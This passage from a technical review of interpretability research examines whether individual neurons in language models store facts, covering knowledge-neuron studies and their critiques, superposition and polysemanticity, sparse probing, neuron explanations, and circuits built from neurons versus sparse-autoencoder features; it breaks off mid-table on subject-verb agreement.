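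This shows that the procedure finds useful places to edit, but the edit could succeed even if the neurons had never contained the old answer. The edit makes each neuron promote $t'$ whenever the neuron is active. For this to work, the neuron must be active on prompts about Ireland's capital, and attribution ensures that it is, because a neuron with zero activation scores zero. The neuron's old write vector hardly matters. The coefficients support this, because the edit adds eight times as much of the new answer as it subtracts of the old one. Most random neurons have activations close to zero at a given position, so rewriting them adds almost nothing. A fairer comparison would use random neurons that are equally active on the prompt.

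In a second experiment, Dai and colleagues tried to erase whole relations. For each of four relations, they took the 20 neurons that appeared most often among its facts and set their write vectors to zero.

| Relation erased | Perplexity on that relation | Perplexity on other relations |
|---|---|---|
| Place of birth | 1,450 → 2,996 | 120.3 → 121.6 |
| Citizenship | 28.0 → 38.3 | 143.6 → 149.5 |
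| Occupation | 2,279 → 5,202 | 120.1 → 125.3 |
| Work location | 58 → 140 | 138.0 → 151.9 |

The damage is clearly selective, but "erasing" is too strong a word for it. If the perplexity refers to the blanked answer, 1,450 corresponds to a typical probability of 0.07%, so BERT could hardly predict people's birthplaces even before the intervention. For citizenship, which it predicted best, the typical probability fell only from 3.6% to 2.6%.

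### Influence, specificity and storage

Three different claims can hide behind the statement that a few neurons "express" a fact.

| Claim about the neurons for Ireland's capital | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| They influence the answer | Changing them changes the probability of "Dublin" |
| They are specific to the fact | The same change has little effect on "Paris" as the capital of France, or on anything else |
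| They store the fact | Before these neurons act, the residual stream identifies the question but doesn't favour "Dublin", and their weights add the answer |

A neuron can meet the first two conditions without storing anything. Suppose earlier layers have already added the direction for "Dublin" to the stream, and a later neuron detects it and adds more. Zeroing this neuron lowers the probability of "Dublin", doubling its activation raises it, and neither affects "Paris", even though the neuron only amplifies a fact stored elsewhere.

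The zeroing and doubling experiments show that knowledge neurons influence BERT's predictions, but the evidence that they are specific to individual facts is mixed. Two facts with different relations shared 0.09 knowledge neurons on average, while two facts with the same relation shared 1.23 out of about four. Some of the neurons may therefore represent the relation "capital of" more than any fact about Ireland.

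Counting shared neurons also doesn't measure effects on other facts. In *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2023) divided the average change in the target fact's probability by the average change for a random fact of another type. They added the ratio for suppressing the neurons to the ratio for enhancing them. For Dai's method on English facts, the sum was 3.9 in a multilingual BERT and 5.2 in a multilingual GPT, or between 2 and 3 per operation, so an unrelated fact changed between a third and half as much as the target. Chen and colleagues' version of the method, which replaces the reference value of zero with one adapted to each architecture, raised the sums only to 4.0 and 5.6. The improvement was much larger on Chinese facts in the multilingual BERT, where the sum rose from 5.6 to 10.3. These figures don't cover the harder case of two facts with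 the same relation.

### Grammar neurons

In *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied the same search to grammar. Their main test used 1,000 sentence pairs like "Carl cures those horses" and "Carl cures that horses", in which the determiner has to agree with the noun. In BERT, one neuron in layer 9 qualified as a knowledge neuron for every pair whose correct determiner was "these" or "those". Another, in layer 10, qualified for 93% of the pairs where "this" was correct and 75% of the pairs where "that" was correct. Neither neuron qualified when the correct determiner had the other grammatical number.

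Zeroing the plural neuron also made words that the search hadn't used, such as "two", "both" and "several", less likely, and made most singular words more likely. These neurons are in the same top layers as the ones for facts, and about as many paraphrases share them. Niu and colleagues conclude that one mechanism probably handles both grammar and facts.

This shows that finding a few high-scoring neurons isn't a sign of factual knowledge in particular. The neurons could still store facts, since the same memory could hold both facts and grammatical patterns. But anyone who takes Dai's result as proof that BERT stores facts in neurons also has to accept that it stores patterns for plural determiners in neurons.

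Niu and colleagues also argue that the neurons depend on superficial cues. Zeroing the plural neuron lowered the probability of "scattered", which occurs more often with plural nouns, even though "scattered rioting" is grammatical. They therefore describe what MLPs store as "token expression patterns" rather than knowledge. A defender could answer that a pattern linking "Ireland" and "capital" to "Dublin" is still stored information, however the model acquired it. The disagreement is partly about what counts as knowledge, but it also concerns behaviour, because a neuron that only encodes which words occur together should fail when a question requires the fact but uses different words.

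Niu and colleagues tested this with ROME, a method that changes the whole down-projection matrix of one layer. After they edited GPT-2 XL to output Rome as the capital of Canada, the model still completed a sentence beginning with "Ottawa" by naming it the capital of Canada. After an edit that made the model's output send people with a toothache to a lawyer, its output still sent people with "tooth pain" to a dentist. The first failure is compatible with a key-value memory, which only retrieves values from keys. The second is harder to explain this way, because a memory that stores the fact rather than the wording should respond to both phrases.

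Their last objection is that the interventions seldom change the model's answer. Zeroing the number neurons reversed at most 5.2% of BERT's choices of determiner. For factual edits, they cite Yao and colleagues (2023), who found that Dai's method produced the new answer in 1.66% to 47.86% of cases, depending on the model and dataset. Dai and colleagues had presented their edits as a proof of concept and suggested that including more neurons would help. Low reliability is a serious problem for an editing method, but it doesn't show that the neurons store nothing, because other neurons might also store the same fact.

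### Backup neurons

Chen and colleagues proposed this explanation in 2023, before Niu and colleagues raised the objection. They call some sets of knowledge neurons "degenerate", a term from biology for different parts that can do the same job. Suppose a fact has ten knowledge neurons. Suppressing only neurons 1 and 2 has little effect, and so does suppressing only neurons 3, 4 and 5, but suppressing all five makes the model lose the fact. Chen and colleagues interpret this to mean that each group stores the fact and the model needs only one of them.

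Formally, a set $D$ is degenerate if

$$P - P_{\setminus S} \le T_{\text{low}} \ \text{ for every proper subset } S \text{ of } D, \qquad P - P_{\setminus D} > T_{\text{high}},$$

where $P$ is the normal probability of the right answer, $P_{\setminus S}$ is its probability with the neurons in $S$ suppressed, and the two thresholds mark a negligible and a large loss. Ten neurons have 1,024 subsets, so Chen and colleagues searched only for pairs, of which there are 45. They first found the neurons that had little effect when suppressed alone and then suppressed these in pairs. They found degenerate pairs in multilingual models and also in BERT and GPT-2, so the backups aren't simply copies of a fact in different languages.

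Their definition can also classify neurons as backups when they aren't. Suppose the right answer has log-odds of 5, and two neurons each contribute 2 of that, independently of each other. The answer's probability is 0.993. Suppressing either neuron lowers it to 0.953, and suppressing both lowers it to 0.731. With thresholds of 0.05 and 0.20, the two count as degenerate, although neither compensates for the other. This happens only because probability changes slowly near 1. Measuring the losses in logits or log-odds would remove this problem.

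To argue that the neurons are useful, Chen and colleagues used the neurons' average activation to separate true statements from false ones. In BERT, this raised the F1 score, a combined measure of precision and recall, from 0.460 to 0.535. Much larger gains elsewhere, including one of 167,150%, came from comparisons where the unaided model scored almost zero. Even a good detector wouldn't show where a fact is stored, because a neuron that only receives the answer from earlier layers could make the same distinction.

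Redundancy may still be common, and the earlier self-repair experiments give some reason to expect it. But it weakens the original claim that a fact is stored in a few identifiable neurons. If a backup can always explain a small effect, researchers can test the storage claim only by searching for the backup.

### The same fact in different words

The step that keeps neurons shared by paraphrases assumes that there are such neurons. The same group later questioned this assumption. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, found the knowledge neurons separately for each phrasing of a fact and calculated a consistency score:

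$$\text{consistency} = \frac{\text{number of neurons found for more than one phrasing}}{\text{number of neurons found for any phrasing}}.$$

If two phrasings have four neurons each and share one, the score is 1/7, or 0.14. In Llama 3 8B, 77% of facts fell below a fixed cut-off for consistency under all three attribution methods, compared with 55% in Llama 2 7B and 42% in GPT-2. These percentages depend on the cut-off, but the scores themselves are low. With Dai's method, the facts counted as consistent in Llama 3 averaged only 0.16, and the others averaged 0.03.

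Noisy attribution could produce low scores even if the model always used the same neurons. All three methods are versions of integrated gradients, so they may make the same errors. The researchers therefore erased the neurons' weights and tested the model on the original phrasing, on paraphrases and on unrelated questions. The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B. The first three scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

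| Facts and neurons erased | Original phrasing | Paraphrases | Unrelated questions | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent facts, neurons for one phrasing | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 4% |
| Inconsistent facts, neurons for one phrasing | 0.34 | 0.04 | 0.90 | 5% |
| Inconsistent facts, neurons for all phrasings | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 105% |
| Inconsistent facts, neurons with high and stable scores | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.88 | 9% |

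The second row is the strongest evidence against a fixed set of neurons for each fact. Erasing the neurons for one phrasing works about a third of the time, but the effect rarely extends to other phrasings. Erasing the neurons for all phrasings does work across phrasings, but it seriously damages the rest of the model.

Chen and colleagues propose that knowledge neurons belong to a query and that attention selects the right ones for it. They don't conclude that facts have no location. Their own method, in the last row, picks neurons whose scores are high on average and vary little across phrasings, and it avoids most of the damage. This result partly supports the older view, since it suggests that some neurons do matter for several phrasings of an inconsistent fact. The evidence is weaker because they apparently also used the test paraphrases to choose the neurons.

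The evidence that attention selects the neurons is less convincing. Weakening the highest attention scores for a query lowered the activation of its knowledge neurons and the probability of the answer, while other neurons changed much less. But MLP neurons read from a stream that attention writes to, so some effect of this kind is unavoidable. Attention might be selecting the neuron that stores the answer, or delivering the answer itself to a neuron that amplifies it.

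### Editing where the fact is not

Researchers have often treated a successful edit as confirmation that they found where the model stores a fact. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this assumption on 652 facts in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. They located each fact by causal tracing, a form of activation patching. It adds random noise to the subject of a prompt, restores the MLP outputs of a few adjacent layers to their normal values, and measures how much the probability of the right answer recovers. They then used ROME to insert a false answer at various layers.

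The tracing results barely helped predict editing success, though they should if a good location makes for a good edit. At layer 6, the usual choice for ROME in this model, the correlation between how much restoring the outputs helped and how well the edit worked was slightly negative, at −0.13. Across all layers and facts, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

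A ceiling effect may account for part of this. ROME succeeded more than 96% of the time at every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last, so there was little variation for the tracing results to predict. They also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening the original fact. In those tests the layer alone explained 58.5% of the variance on average, which left more to explain, but tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

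They don't take this to mean that tracing is wrong. Tracing measures where a model carries information about a fact, while editing tests where someone can override that information, and an earlier or later layer may work just as well for overriding it. Niu and colleagues conclude, more optimistically, that a fuller account of the mechanism, including attention, would improve editing. Either way, Dai's 34.4% success rate is evidence that the neurons are a good place to insert an answer, but much weaker evidence that the old answer was there. The experiments comparing tracing with editing tested whole layers, so they don't directly rule out a closer link for individual neurons.

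Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, show why a failed edit to random components can be misleading too. They selected the 16 attention heads in a 7-billion-parameter model whose activations best distinguished true answers from false ones. A standard edit to these heads made the model more truthful, while the same kind of edit to random heads usually did nothing. But when they trained the best possible edit for each set of heads, the random heads often did as well as the selected ones. When they edited 24 random heads one at a time, 5 were each enough to match fine-tuning across the model.

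The result applies more to Dai's edits than to the zeroing experiments. An optimised edit to a head can set the direction added to the residual stream, and so can rewriting a neuron's write vector. Zeroing or doubling a neuron leaves its trained direction unchanged, so it is much less able to create new behaviour. Dai's random neurons received a simple fixed edit, like the random heads in Wang and Veitch's first test, so their failure doesn't show what an optimised edit in the same places would have done.

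### The same neurons for many facts

The most direct challenge to the storage claim is Balogh's *Darkness Visible* (2026), a study of GPT-2 small. Balogh examined the 3,072 neurons in the model's last MLP and identified 27 that are active in regular combinations across ordinary text. He calls them routing neurons because their pattern of activity indicates whether the layer is about to improve the current prediction or make it worse. Some push the prediction towards common words like "the" and "in".

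He then applied Dai's attribution method to 20 factual prompts and took the 20 highest-ranking neurons in this layer for each prompt. On average, 7.3 of them were routing neurons, compared with 0.18 expected by chance. Eight of the routing neurons each ranked in the top 20 for 16 to 19 of the 20 prompts. A neuron that stored Paris as the answer to one question shouldn't also keep ranking highly for questions about Jupiter or the symbol for gold.

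Zeroing each prompt's top 20 neurons raised the probability of the right answer by 8.0 percentage points on average. The probability rose for 17 of the 20 prompts, barely changed for two and fell for one. Balogh concludes that high attribution scores reflected the neurons' influence on the answer rather than storage of it. These neurons affect the answer a great deal, but mostly by promoting competing words.

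The direction of the effect is surprising because a single neuron's integrated gradient from zero equals the drop in the right answer's probability when that neuron is zeroed. Removing neurons with high positive scores should therefore lower the probability. Interactions among 20 neurons could reverse this. Or the ranking may have used the size of the score and ignored its sign, in which case it would include neurons that lower the right answer's probability. Dai's threshold would exclude those neurons.

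The two searches also differ in ways that could explain why the same neurons recurred in Balogh's. Dai and colleagues searched all 12 layers of BERT and kept about four neurons that several paraphrases shared. Facts with different relations shared almost none of these neurons. Balogh searched one layer of GPT-2 and always kept 20 neurons, which makes it more likely to include neurons that are influential on every prompt. BERT reads the text on both sides of a blank, while GPT-2 predicts only from what comes before, and Balogh leaves open whether his conclusion applies to BERT. He doesn't report zeroing 20 random neurons with similar activity, a comparison that would show how much of the 8-point rise is specific to the neurons he selected.

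Balogh calls the "routing" scheme diagnostic, and his results don't show that it is causal. When he zeroed the neuron that best indicates which path the layer is taking, perplexity changed by less than 0.1%. Zeroing all 20 neurons in its group raised perplexity on ordinary text by 2.1%, so the group helps with typical predictions even if it hinders rare factual ones.

Balogh has separate evidence that this layer seldom retrieves facts. For 160 factual prompts, he added up the contributions of the neurons outside the routing group, starting with the largest. The right answer was among the top ten words for only 18 prompts, mostly phrases with few possible endings, such as the speed of light in kilometres "per second". None of the 15 capitals appeared. He also took five pairs of prompts about different countries and copied the activations of the top 20 neurons from one prompt to the other,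 but this never transferred the first country's capital.

In Balogh's account, attention has brought the answer into the residual stream before the last MLP acts. But by then the stream also contains the outputs of 11 earlier MLPs, any of which could have supplied the answer. Balogh cites work in which MLPs in the middle layers promote the right answer. His experiments are good evidence against facts being stored in the final layer of GPT-2 small, but a search for stored facts would have to start in the earlier layers.

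## How polysemanticity and superposition undermine single neurons

Balogh kept finding the same few neurons behind unrelated facts. Neurons with several unrelated roles are common in language models. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* reports that one neuron in a small model is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. An experimenter who zeroed this neuron and tested only Korean prompts could easily conclude that it was specific to Korean.

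### Why a network would share its neurons

One explanation is superposition, which lets a network represent more features than it has neurons. A feature here is a property of the input, such as being in Korean. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained small networks to squeeze $n$ artificial features into $m$ hidden dimensions and then recover them:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b).$$

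The vector $x$ lists how strongly each feature is present, and each column of $W$ is the direction that represents one feature. The network reads a feature back by taking the dot product of $h$ with that feature's direction.

With five features and two dimensions, the number of features the network kept depended on how rare they were. When they were nearly always present, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and ignored the rest. When each was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

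The smallest case, with two features and one dimension, shows why sharing a dimension helps more when features are rare. Suppose each feature is either 0 or 1 and appears independently with probability $p$. If the network uses the dimension only for feature A, it misses feature B whenever B appears, so the average squared error is $p$. The features can instead share the dimension, with A pushing the hidden value to +1 and B pushing it to −1. The ReLU turns negative readings into zeros, so the network recovers each feature perfectly when it appears alone. When both appear, they cancel and the network misses both, so the average squared error is $2p^2$. At $p = 0.5$, the two strategies are equally good. At $p = 0.01$, sharing cuts the error from 0.01 to 0.0002.

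Interference is the error that features cause in one another's readings. Without the ReLU, a reading of −1 for an absent feature would be an error, and Elhage and colleagues' linear networks never stored more features than they had dimensions.

Real layers have much more room. A space with $n$ dimensions has only $n$ perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with $n$. Many features of language are also rare. For example, most words have nothing to do with Martin Luther King.

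In these networks, the hidden layer had no nonlinearity, so its axes were as arbitrary as those of the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues therefore also trained networks with ten features and five ReLU neurons. When features were present at least half the time, every neuron represented a single feature. When they were present 5 to 8% of the time, every neuron represented several. At frequencies in between, the networks contained both kinds of neuron. The researchers consider it very unclear how much of this applies to real models.

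### Polysemanticity without superposition

Superposition is only one reason a neuron can be polysemantic. Suppose two features lie along $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ and $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$ in a layer of two neurons. This isn't superposition, because the layer has no more features than neurons and the directions are perpendicular. Yet both neurons respond to both features, and zeroing either neuron removes half of each feature.

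A calculation can also require mixed neurons. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives the example of multiplying two numbers with

$$xy = \frac{(x+y)^2 - (x-y)^2}{4}.$$

A network can do this with some neurons that respond to $x+y$ and others that respond to $x-y$. These neurons look polysemantic to someone who varies $x$ and $y$ separately. A reader of the post adds that a neuron may represent a single concept that the researcher doesn't know. A neuron that tracked entropy, for instance, would respond both to heating and to the mixing of two gases.

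In *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, Lecomte et al. use theory and experiments to show that neurons can also become polysemantic by chance, even when there are enough of them for every feature. Before training, a neuron's random weights may make it the best match for two unrelated features, and training can then strengthen both links. If 1,000 features each start on a neuron chosen at random from 10,000, about 50 pairs of features will share a neuron.

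Listing what a neuron responds to therefore can't show that a model uses superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) sets a stricter test, in which the feature directions must not be perpendicular and a decoder must recover more features than the layer has dimensions. The Alignment Forum post doesn't demonstrate the alternative causes in a real model, and it still attributes a substantial share of polysemanticity to superposition.

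What an experimenter can do about polysemanticity depends on its cause. If the features are perpendicular, an experimenter who finds their directions can remove one without affecting the others. In superposition, removing one feature's direction also removes part of every feature that isn't perpendicular to it. If the angle between two directions is $\theta$, the lost share is $\cos^2\theta$. This is only 1% when the cosine is 0.1, but the losses can add up when many features overlap.

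### Three features in two neurons

A small example shows what superposition does to a single-neuron intervention. Two neurons represent three features along directions 120 degrees apart:

$$v_1 = (1, 0), \qquad v_2 = \left(-\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \qquad v_3 = \left(-\tfrac12, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right).$$

The two entries are the activations of neurons 1 and 2 when the feature is present at full strength. According to Elhage and colleagues, this triangle is the best arrangement for three equally important and equally rare features in two dimensions. Later layers read each feature by taking the dot product of the activations with its direction and applying a ReLU. The table gives the readings for features 1, 2 and 3, in that order.

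| Feature present | No intervention | Neuron 1 at zero | Neuron 2 at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Feature 2 | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0.75, 0 | 0, 0.25, 0.25 |
| Feature 3 | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0.75 | 0, 0.25, 0.25 |

Zeroing neuron 1 removes feature 1 completely and a quarter of features 2 and 3. Zeroing neuron 2 leaves feature 1 intact but removes three quarters of features 2 and 3, and later layers can no longer distinguish between those two.

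Ablating one neuron therefore damages several features. Zeroing neuron 2, for example, damages features 2 and 3 equally. A researcher who tested only feature 2 would see a large effect and might wrongly conclude that the neuron is specific to that feature.

Features can also partly survive in the neurons that the experimenter leaves unchanged. If later layers act on any reading above 0.5, zeroing neuron 1 won't change behaviour that depends on feature 2, even though the neuron carries a quarter of that feature. The problem is worse when more neurons share a feature. If a feature is spread evenly over 100 neurons, zeroing one removes only 1% of it, and activating one alone supplies only 1%, so no single neuron is necessary or sufficient for the feature. This could produce the kind of redundancy that Chen and colleagues found among knowledge neurons.

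The effect of patching a neuron depends on the pair of inputs. Features 2 and 3 put neuron 1 at the same value, so patching it from one input to the other has no effect, while patching neuron 2 turns feature 2 into feature 3. Turning feature 1 into feature 2 requires patching both neurons, which raises the reading of feature 2 from 0 to 1. Patching either neuron alone raises it to only 0.25, and patching neuron 1 alone also raises the reading of feature 3 to 0.25, although neither input contains that feature. A matched pair of prompts thus doesn't guarantee that the measured effect passes through the feature on which the prompts differ.

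The triangle requires activations well below zero, which gated neurons can have but ReLU neurons can't. When Elhage and colleagues used ReLU neurons, three features in two neurons formed a kind of binary code instead. In such a code, feature A might activate only neuron 1, feature B only neuron 2, and feature C both. Zeroing neuron 1 then removes A and makes C look like B.

### What sparse probing found

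A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property of a text from a model's activations. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) limited each probe to a small number $k$ of MLP neurons. If a probe works with $k = 1$, that neuron closely tracks the property. They tested more than 100 features in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

For 21 compound terms, such as "social security", the researchers looked for neurons that respond to the whole term but not to either word in other combinations. Many neurons made this distinction almost perfectly. On a much wider range of text, however, the same neurons also responded to many unrelated phrases. One neuron in layer 1 of the smallest model was active on "prime factors" and on a phrase beginning with "International". Looking at its strongest activations wouldn't have revealed this, because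 16 of the top 20 examples in a sample of 10 billion tokens were German words that begin with "Schönhe".

Several polysemantic neurons together can still identify a phrase. Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons in one layer that all responded to "social security" but differed in what else they responded to. The sum of their activations separated the term almost perfectly from every other combination they observed. Compound terms are well suited to superposition because only one two-word phrase can end at each position, so the neurons never have to represent two at once.

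This is good evidence that polysemantic neurons work in combination, but the evidence for how much superposition each layer uses is less direct. Gurnee and colleagues worked out that neurons storing phrases in superposition should have large input weights and strongly negative biases (constants that keep a neuron off unless its input is strong). They found this pattern mostly in the first quarter of the layers. But other mechanisms might also produce it, and measuring it doesn't show how many features a layer represents.

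The middle layers contained much more specific neurons. Some responded almost only to French text, others to patent documents or to code in the programming language Go. In the 1-billion-parameter model, one neuron was active on the keyword "return" in Go but not in other languages.

Zeroing the French neuron in the 70-million-parameter model increased the prediction loss on French text by 8% on average and barely affected other text. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, zeroing one neuron increased the loss by only 0.2%. The larger model has about 524,000 neurons, compared with 12,000 in the smaller one, so other neurons may serve much of the same function. Gurnee and colleagues also found that larger models sometimes split a broad feature into several narrower ones, each with its own neuron. The small effect doesn't show which of these explanations is right.

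Even these neurons may not represent only one thing. The French neuron is also active on French names in other languages, and many of the code neurons switch off inside comments. Rare exceptions are especially hard to find. One neuron identified the titles of scientific papers with an F1 score above 0.95, but titles accounted for less than half of its activations. The rest were section headings, which random samples of ordinary text seldom include. Gurnee and colleagues therefore call such neurons only apparently monosemantic, meaning they seem to respond to a single feature. In addition, all the models they studied belong to one family and were trained on the same data.

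In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) looked for units other than neurons. They trained a sparse autoencoder on a one-layer transformer, and Anthropic's summary of the work reports more than 4,000 features in a layer of 512 neurons. Superposition predicts more features than neurons, but the count depends on how many features the researchers allow the autoencoder to have.

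### Do explanations of neurons predict their effects?

Researchers at OpenAI used GPT-4 to write short explanations for about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL. They scored each explanation by having GPT-4 use it to predict the neuron's activations on sample texts. Only 5,203 explanations accounted for more than half of the variance, according to *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested 300 of the explanations that scored at least 0.8.

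They first tested whether each neuron responded to what its explanation described and to nothing else. The neurons were active on 64% of the phrases that matched their explanations, and the explanations covered 50% of the phrases that activated the neurons. The average F1 score was 0.56, compared with zero when they paired explanations with random neurons. One neuron explained as "days of the week" didn't respond to "Thursday" in one test sentence, but did respond to part of a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

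GPT-4's scores missed these errors because each score used only ten texts, five with the neuron's strongest activations and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron responds to "2000" but not to "2001", and the explanation mentions both years. A random text rarely contains "2001", so the explanation will usually get a perfect score. However, Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero as a response, so an explanation that correctly describes a neuron's strong activations could fail because of weak ones.

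Their causal test was harder to pass. They grouped neurons by concept, such as numbers or locations, and chose tasks that depend on the concept, such as naming a country's capital. They then patched neurons from a prompt about one country into a prompt about another and counted how often the model gave the first country's capital. They repeated this with growing shares of a layer's neurons, ranked by GPT-4's explanations, at random, or by how selectively each neuron responded to the relevant words in the test prompts.

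On most tasks, choosing neurons by their explanations worked about as well as choosing them at random. It worked better for numbers, but still far less well than ranking neurons by selective activation. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons with the most selective responses produced about 80% of the effect of patching the whole layer. Dai and colleagues had found that high activation is a poor guide to a neuron's effect, but they didn't require the neurons to be inactive elsewhere. Selective activation is evidently a better guide, at least for choosing large groups of neurons.

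Huang and colleagues found no task on which patching a single neuron changed the model's behaviour. They take this as evidence that individual neurons are the wrong unit for explaining causal effects. However, their test covered only a few concepts and counted only complete changes in the model's answer, so it could miss partial effects like that of Miller and Neo's " an" neuron, which recovered half of a logit difference in a closely related model. The explanations may also have failed because they described useful neurons badly.

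### Ranges of activation

A neuron that responds to several concepts might still take a different value for each. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, therefore assign concepts to ranges of activation instead of whole neurons. They calculate the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of a unit's activation on texts about a concept, and use the range

$$[\mu - 2.5\sigma,\ \mu + 2.5\sigma].$$

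To erase the concept, they set the unit to zero only when its activation falls inside this range. Arora and colleagues use a simpler version of the same idea when they label a gated neuron's positive and negative activations separately.

In the three-feature example, neuron 1 has an activation of 1 for feature 1 and −½ for each of the other two. Zeroing it only when it is close to 1 removes feature 1 without affecting the others, but only if features appear one at a time. If features 1 and 2 are both present, the activation is ½ and the rule misses feature 1. No activation range on neuron 1 can separate feature 2 from feature 3, because both set it to −½.

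The units Haider and colleagues studied are coordinates of a layer's hidden state. A transformer's hidden state has no privileged basis, so their results don't apply directly to MLP neurons. They tested the models on classification tasks and intervened in the second-to-last layer, on 50% of the coordinates in fine-tuned GPT-2 and 30% in Llama 3.2 3B. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the models lost on the concept the researchers wanted to erase and on the dataset's other concepts.

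| Model and dataset | Target, whole unit | Target, range | Others, whole unit | Others, range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, news topics | 87.1 | 84.9 | 15.5 | 6.3 |
| GPT-2, encyclopedia categories | 81.0 | 78.2 | 15.4 | 1.5 |
| Llama, news topics | 93.4 | 93.5 | 66.0 | 48.4 |
| Llama, encyclopedia categories | 99.2 | 98.6 | 91.2 | 66.3 |

Using ranges does less damage to the other concepts in all four rows, and less damage to Llama's general text prediction. When the target was a news topic, perplexity rose from 7.0 to 8.0 instead of to 12.8. Part of this improvement is automatic, because zeroing a unit only within a range changes fewer activations than zeroing it every time. In Llama, the other concepts still lost 48 to 66 points, so the intervention was far from specific.

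Haider and colleagues report that activations on texts about any one concept are close to normally distributed, with limited overlap between concepts in the most relevant units. A coordinate that adds up many small, unrelated contributions should also be close to normally distributed, so the normal shape isn't evidence that concepts have separate ranges. The ranges are also wide. If the activations for two concepts have the same standard deviation and their means are one standard deviation apart, the range for one concept contains 93% of the activations for the other.

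Their measure of polysemanticity has a similar weakness. More than 60% of the coordinates in the top 30% by activity for positive film reviews were also in the top 30% for negative ones. A coordinate that is large on every input would count towards this overlap even if it represented neither sentiment.

*Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) argues that measurements on individual MLP neurons confuse unrelated concepts with different meanings of the same word. A neuron that detects the word "bank" is active in texts about rivers and in texts about money, so it would look polysemantic to someone who compared only the topics, even though it has one simple function. This confusion could make polysemanticity seem more common than it is, but it doesn't explain the neurons in Gurnee and colleagues' study that respond to phrases with no word in common.

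### What a measured effect still shows

An intervention's effect is real even if the neuron is polysemantic. Zeroing one neuron in the smallest Pythia model worsened the model's predictions of French text, and that result holds whatever else the neuron responds to. So does a natural indirect effect measured between two prompts.

Calling the unit "the French neuron" also implies that its main function is to represent French. A large effect on French text isn't enough to establish this, because the neuron may matter just as much for text that the experimenter never tried. Even a neuron that affects only French may be responding to something narrower, such as French verbs, or broader, such as anything to do with France.

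## Neurons compared with learned features in circuits

By 2024, many interpretability researchers had concluded that neurons were too polysemantic for circuit analysis and that learned features should replace them. One group had extracted about 34 million learned features from Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, according to *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026). *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes moving beyond the neuron as the field's consensus. Arora and colleagues challenged this view by building circuits for the same behaviour from neurons and from learned features and comparing the circuits' sizes.

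### What a sparse autoencoder leaves out

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) turns an activation vector $x$ into a longer list of features $f$, most of them zero, and then tries to rebuild $x$ from that list:

$$f = g\bigl(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\bigr), \qquad x = W_{\text{dec}}f + b_{\text{dec}} + \varepsilon.$$

Here $g$ is a nonlinearity such as ReLU, and $\varepsilon$ is the reconstruction error, the part of $x$ that the features do not capture. Leaving $\varepsilon$ out changes the model's predictions for reasons unrelated to the circuit. Adding it back makes the computation exact again, but part of the computation then runs through a vector that nobody has interpreted. Neurons have no such error, because the sum of $h_k w_k$ is exactly the MLP's output.

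Arora and colleagues included the error as a node in their SAE circuits if its attribution score was high enough. One error node can contain thousands of numbers, so comparing circuits by node count somewhat favours the SAEs.

### Faithfulness and completeness

Two measures show whether a set of nodes $C$ accounts for a behaviour. Let $m(C)$ be the average outcome when the experimenter keeps the nodes in $C$ and sets all others to their means. Let $m(M)$ be the outcome for the intact model, $m(\varnothing)$ the outcome with every node at its mean, and $\overline{C}$ all the nodes outside $C$. Then

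$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}, \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{m(\overline{C}) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}.$$

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, despite the name, a completeness of 0. Suppose the logit difference is 4 in the intact model and 0 with every node ablated. If it is 3.8 with only the nodes outside the circuit ablated and 0.2 with only the circuit ablated, faithfulness is 0.95 and completeness is 0.05. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) notes that faithfulness can exceed 1 when the ablated neurons were, on balance, suppressing the behaviour.

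A circuit should be judged on both faithfulness and completeness. If two groups of neurons can each do the whole job, a circuit containing only one group has a faithfulness of 1, but its completeness is also 1, because the other group can still do the job when the circuit is removed. If both groups are needed, a circuit containing only one has a perfect completeness of 0 but a faithfulness of 0.

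### Subject-verb agreement with 200 neurons

Arora and colleagues tested the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on four kinds of sentence, with 300 training pairs and 40 test pairs for each.

| Sentence type | Prompt | Right verb | Changed prompt | Right verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | The parents | are | The parent | is |
| Inside a relative clause | The athlete that the managers | like | The athlete that the manager | likes |
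| After a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like | does | The athletes that the managers like | do |
| After a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars | have | The secretary near the cars | has |

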